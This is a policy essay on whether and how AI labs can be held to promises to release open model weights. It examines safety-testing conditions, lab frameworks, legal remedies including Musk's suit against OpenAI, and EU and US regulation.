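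However, attackers get the same model, and defenders may need longer to repair a flaw than attackers need to exploit it. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. Labs could also meet some of the defenders' needs by giving trusted organizations a less restricted model, as Mistral did before it published Large 4, but this helps only those approved before an attack begins. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), an essay by a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, notes the value of having a liable party to turn to after a break-in, as Hugging Face did. The victim of an attack with a modified open-weight model may never learn who ran it.

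Another argument for publishing is continuity, since downloaded copies keep working when a government forces a vendor to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic. But copies of a dangerous model would keep working too. Customers who rely on a hosting company get less protection, because a government can order the host to stop serving the model. Continuity requires only that some adequate open-weight model exists, so it is a weak reason for every lab to publish its newest one.

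The broadest argument for publishing weights is that if only a few companies hold the best ones, they have the power to decide who may use them, for what and at what price. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* adds that a variety of models could keep people's thinking from becoming too similar. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against limiting open models to already familiar capabilities, though it concedes that a bad release may be impossible to withdraw. It also raises the concern that vague legal standards, drawn mostly from the practice of closed developers, discourage open releases.

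Publishing weights does more to spread the use of a model than the ability to build one. Training still takes a lot of money and hardware, so the public depends on whichever companies or governments will pay for it. According to the Cornell essay, industrial policy may be behind China's open models, and there is self-interest on every side. Self-interest is a good reason to ask both camps for evidence, but it doesn't make either camp's arguments wrong.

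The strength of these arguments depends on what is already public. The first capable open-weight model gives researchers, defenders and customers far more than the tenth, so another release brings less danger and less benefit if comparable weights are already available. Decisions are hardest for a model well ahead of every other open-weight model, because the danger and the benefits are both greatest.

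### Safety conditions in a release promise

A lab that unconditionally promises to publish a model's weights commits itself before it has finished testing the model. The tests can then prevent a dangerous release only if the lab is willing to withhold the model, which would mean the promise had an unstated condition. The lab may also be tempted to read borderline results generously, because a postponement would embarrass it.

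Promising to release weights "subject to safety testing" lets a developer withhold a model that fails, but the developer can also use the condition to explain almost any delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether a test failed, is still running or never began. For example, when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for safety testing in July 2025, Altman did not say what result would allow a release or give a new date.

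#### Thresholds in published frameworks

Many large labs have published frameworks that limit how dangerous a model may be and state what the company will do if a model exceeds the limit. In October 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues) counted thirteen organizations with such a framework. At least six of them, including five that have published weights, took competitors' models into account. The table gives the rules as they stood then.

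| Company | How other models affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones, and would announce this |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
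| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Meta's rule relies most heavily on marginal risk. If three equally dangerous models are already public, an attack can hardly depend on the release of a fourth. OpenAI's rule is more limited, because the company says it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would still be more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge each other's models and safeguards accurately enough to apply such rules. They add that some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second model can add to the harm even if it is no worse than the first.

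Unlike most of these rules, the framework by Tse and colleagues was written for releases that a company cannot reverse. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, developed it with Z.ai. It sets lower capability limits for open weights, so an ability that would be acceptable behind an API can be too dangerous to publish. Developers following it should also assess how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker modified it.

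The framework sorts models into three zones. A lab may publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and should suspend a red one. According to the framework, which Z.ai co-wrote, the company released GLM-5.3 in the way recommended for yellow models. Security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework bases the zones on an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and society's defences rather than on a decisive score. That is reasonable because these can change a lot, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

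A framework also does not help outsiders if the lab never reports how it applied it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. With Muse Spark Open in October 2026, Meta at least reported that the model met its thresholds.

#### What a lab could disclose

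A better promise would name the condition for release and set a date for announcing whether it was met. For example, a lab could promise to publish a model's weights by 31 October unless a version it has deliberately made dangerous exceeds a stated score in tests, and to announce the result by 24 October either way. The lab could still withhold the weights, but people would know whether the tests had finished.

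After a delay, outsiders would need to know when the tests began and ended, which threshold applied and how close the model came to it. They would also need the test results for a deliberately modified version of the model, both before and after any change the lab made, and the names and dates of the baseline models.

Some details of safety tests could help attackers, especially in biology. A lab can leave out the test questions and methods and still publish the dates, the type of risk and the overall result. It could also let an outside evaluator confirm this information. METR's review of gpt-oss was a start, but OpenAI had to approve the text. An evaluator that could publish its verdict without permission would be more convincing.

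Outsiders can check a safety reason for withholding a model without the lab's help by comparing that model with those already available to download. If xAI cited misuse as its reason for not publishing Grok 3, for instance, it would have to explain how a model from February 2025 would add to the danger from Kimi K3. Meta has a more plausible case for withholding Muse Wonder, which is newer and stronger than the model it published. Selling access to Muse Wonder is consistent with a safety reason, because Meta can still monitor its customers and shut the service down.

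## What can hold a lab to a release promise

No law obliges a company to publish a model's weights just because an executive said it would. Anyone who wants to hold a lab to such a promise needs a contract, a false statement, a founding document or pressure outside the courts. As far as public records show, nobody has sued a lab for failing to release promised weights.

### Contracts with customers and investors

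Only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it. A customer would have to show that the lab agreed to deliver specific weights by a specific date in return for something, and that the lab's failure to do so cost the customer money. A post on X rarely meets that test, because the lab requires nothing in return and the wording is often too vague for a court to say what would breach it.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person suing must show a clear promise, reasonable reliance that the lab could have foreseen, and a loss. A post with a firm deadline, like Mistral's, would help show a clear promise. But courts often award only what the person lost by relying on the promise. For someone who left rented chips idle for a week, that could easily be less than the cost of a lawsuit.

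Large buyers can bargain for a delivery date before they sign. Reflection AI's agreements with its early customers name no price, according to FutureSearch, so those customers have no payment to withhold. Investors could pay in instalments as a lab publishes its models, but their interests may change. Once a model sells well, its owners gain by keeping it closed, and they can agree to drop the publication condition without asking the developers waiting for the model.

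### Misleading statements

Consumer law covers statements to the public. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. State attorneys general have similar powers, and in some states customers who lost money can sue.

A regulator would have a better case for deception if the lab never planned to publish the weights, or kept advertising them after dropping the plan, since a broken promise is not deceptive in itself. The proof would probably be in internal messages, which a regulator can demand but an ordinary user cannot. A customer who paid for API access because of the promise would have a stronger claim than someone who was only waiting for a free download. The Commission's staff warned about "open first, closed later" tactics in 2023, but the Commission has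 brought no known case over promised weights.

Securities law protects people who trade a company's shares. To win a claim, they generally have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that the statement caused their loss. Listed companies also get some protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings.

Musk's posts have led to lawsuits that tested these rules. In 2018 he tweeted that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private, and the US securities regulator sued. He and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years. A jury later cleared him and Tesla in a shareholders' suit over the same tweet. Twitter shareholders also sued him for fraud and won at trial. Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reports that he has appealed.

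Those cases concerned deals worth billions to shareholders. Investors would find it much harder to show that they lost money over the weights of Grok 3, an old model that xAI had offered to give away. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra found that share prices tend not to react to announcements that a company can easily withdraw, so there may be no loss to recover.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lab can also write openness into its founding documents, as OpenAI did in December 2015. Its non-profit certificate of incorporation states that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Its launch announcement added that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work. Neither document named a model or a date, and the phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" left OpenAI wide discretion.

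Other documents weakened the commitment further. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put in $38 million in its early years, first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology public. He withdrew the suit in June and filed a new case in federal court in August. By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was mainly about money and control. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to remain a non-profit. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal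 of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

#### Who may sue

Much of the argument before the verdict was about whether Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claims. OpenAI (2026) says in a court filing that the judge dismissed claims in which Musk sought to recover money for the non-profit instead of himself. In an earlier motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that he also lacked standing to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and that no such trust existed.

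According to MLex (2026), Musk and OpenAI were still arguing over California's law on charitable solicitations on 30 April 2026, during the trial. Musk said the law lets a donor act when a charity misuses a gift it asked for. OpenAI answered that the law created no charitable trust in this case.

A developer who never donated to OpenAI would have a weaker case than Musk. State attorneys general supervise charities and can enforce their charitable purposes, but California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in 2025.

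#### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to decide. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for his three counts. The American Bazaar gives these dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first is three years before he filed the federal case, and the second is two years before.

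The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, or whether the sentence about open source bound it to publish anything.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said that such findings can rarely be appealed because the rule is usually clear. No reported ruling had overturned the verdict by early December 2026.

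The time limit for suing is a particular problem with a general commitment to openness, because a lab can move away from it gradually. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 without publishing its weights. If a three-year limit had started then, it would have expired eight months before Musk's first lawsuit. A dated promise at least makes clear when a complaint can begin.

#### Founding documents for a company

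OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A lab with this legal form could include publishing weights in its purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Large investors would therefore be best placed to enforce openness, but they may prefer the revenue from a closed model.

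### What the law grants to open models

Governments can also encourage openness by regulating open models more lightly. This affects release promises only if a lab must publish the weights to qualify.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Providers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and pass it on. The exemption also requires them to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt providers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content.

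Models that pose a systemic risk get no exemption, and the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below this limit. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations even if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Its Apache 2.0 licence meets the other condition.

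Beam has the same licence, but it probably exceeds the limit of 10²⁵ operations. Reflection used 6,144 newer chips for nearly four weeks of general training. The chips would have reached the limit in that time by running at a little under 30% of their peak speed, which is a normal rate, and the reinforcement learning added more operations.

Their licences alone probably disqualify Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open from the open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines do not accept a licence as free and open-source if some commercial users need separate permission. The exemption is therefore of little use for the flagship models that labs most often promise in advance.

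The exemption under these rules begins only when the weights are public, so a promise to release them gives a lab no benefit. A lab that sells a model through an API before releasing its weights has to prepare the documentation for the API launch, so publishing them a few weeks later saves it little work.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of open and closed models to take safety measures before release. Because developers cannot easily monitor weights after publication, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation beforehand. A lab that follows it may need more time before publishing a model's weights.

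#### The American exemption

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced AI models before release. Officials showed it to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it provides for a 30-day review of closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released.

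It is unclear whether the White House's review framework counts a model as open when a lab already sells it through an API and has promised to release the weights. If the promise is enough, a lab could avoid a month of review by announcing open weights and never publishing them. It fits the reported definition better to count the model as closed until people can download it, so that the promise alone would not exempt it, but outsiders cannot check the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of September, the White House had not published the framework and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

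The exemption may not last either. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might include open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models that reach the frontier. FutureSearch, however, describes the exemption as finalized that month. No public document shows which account is right, so an American lab should not count on the exemption when it sets a release date.

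#### Whether a review can delay the weights

Government involvement has already slowed one closed release. In June 2026, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted users, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Just Security stresses that the June order created no compulsory licensing, and argues that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Both can be true, because a company may be legally free to refuse a review but unwilling to anger a government that is also a customer and controls its exports.

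A review of open weights could hold up a release for longer than the official 30 days. During the review, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Moonshot gave outside engineers early access to Kimi K3 so they could prepare the software to run it, but a lab under review might have to postpone that work until the review ends. The government has also asked companies for versions as close to the final release as possible, so it would find any problem just before the promised date.

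#### The ban that Washington debated

Mozilla writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. The debate was about Chinese models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights in general.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several proposals from 2025 to restrict Chinese models, including an order that would have made American hosts of these models liable for security breaches. Another would have put Chinese labs on the Entity List, effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of the proposals, but the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort.

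"Declined" may be too final a word, because the administration defended open weights that month but also accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table" in such cases (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In August the treatment of Chinese open models was still "far from resolved" (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). An American company waiting for promised Chinese weights therefore has to consider both whether they will arrive and whether it will be allowed to use them.

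### Public scores and reputation

Anyone can keep a public record of release promises by saving the wording and the date, then checking whether the files can be downloaded. Mozilla's chart has a category for promised weights, which is a simple version of such a record. A fuller one would also note the licence and any change of deadline.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on a different set of AI commitments, eight pledges that the White House secured in 2023. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. The researchers turned the pledges into a detailed list of criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

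OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get no credit. Release promises are easier to check, because anyone can see whether the weights are available. But when a lab blames a delay on safety tests and does not publish them, outsiders again have difficulty checking its explanation.

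The White House commitments also had a wording problem that release promises share. They applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so companies could argue that a particular model was not covered. They were also to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. The percentages do not apply to release promises, because the study did not test whether companies published particular models on time.

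Publicity works only if someone then treats the lab differently. Developers can stop building on its models, and hosting companies can decline to prepare for its next launch. This matters most to a lab that releases models often and needs their help each time, and less to a company that earns its money elsewhere or has lost interest in open models. xAI has not released the weights of Grok 3 despite months of public complaints.

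### What a stronger promise would look like

A lab could make its promise much easier to enforce by settling the details when it launches the API. Suppose it wrote:

> We will publish the checkpoint with this hash, or a later version of the same model, under Apache 2.0 by 31 March. We will withhold it only if the named evaluator finds that it exceeds the attached danger limits, or if a government forbids publication. We will announce the result by 24 March. If we miss the date, we will explain why within seven days and set a new one.

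Allowing a lab to release a later version instead would let it keep improving the model, as Mistral did with Large 4. The hash would still identify a fallback version, so the lab could not use further training as an excuse to delay indefinitely. If the lab attached the licence, hosting companies would know from the start whether they will need a contract.

Even this promise leaves the files with the lab. The lab could go further by depositing them with a third party instructed to publish on the promised date unless a stated condition applies. Companies that buy important software sometimes make a similar arrangement, in which an agent holds the source code and hands it over if the vendor goes bankrupt. For weights, the agent would have to check the hash and confirm that the model runs. The deposit would also remain in place if the lab changed owners, as xAI did when SpaceX took it over in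 the month the Grok 3 weights were due.

Free software has a useful precedent for enforcing release promises. In 1998 the company behind Qt, a toolkit for building the windows and menus of programs, made an agreement with the KDE community, whose desktop software depends on it. If the company publishes no free version of Qt for twelve months, a joint foundation may release the toolkit under a permissive licence. The foundation needs only the legal right to do this, because Qt's code is already public. A foundation for unreleased weights would also need a copy of the files, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

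A lab could reduce that risk by depositing an encrypted copy and dividing the key among five trustees, so that any three could unlock it. That protects against one careless or dishonest trustee, but three together could still publish the weights too early, and nobody could take them back.

A financial penalty would not require storing the weights elsewhere, but it would have to exceed what the lab saves by delaying. If publishing a model would cost a lab $2.5 million a month in lost sales, delay would still be cheaper with a penalty of $1 million a month. The lab would also have to sign the agreement with someone who has a reason to collect, such as a foundation that represents developers.

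### The objection to binding promises

If breaking a promise carries a penalty, labs may make fewer promises. Altman could hardly have accepted a penalty in March 2025 for a model still at an early stage, so developers might have heard nothing until the summer and lost some useful notice. But labs could still make vague announcements alongside binding ones, and people would be able to tell them apart. A lab that already sells the model has less reason to refuse a binding promise, because it has the files and can choose a release date it expects to meet.

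A more serious danger is that a penalty for lateness could push a lab to publish an unsafe model. Özcan and colleagues argue that a decision to publish should rest on demonstrated safety, not on precedent or commercial pressure, and such a penalty is commercial pressure. The more a lab stands to lose by missing a release date, the more important it is that an independent evaluator decides whether the model is safe enough to publish.

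No list of conditions will cover every danger, and a lab may discover a new one the day before publication. The lab should be able to stop the release for reasons the promise does not cover, and so should the trustees if they hold the files. This leaves a loophole, but a promise without one would be reckless because nobody can recall published weights. The duty to explain a missed date can be much stricter, because a lab can almost always say that it has stopped a release, and who decided to stop it, without revealing anything dangerous.
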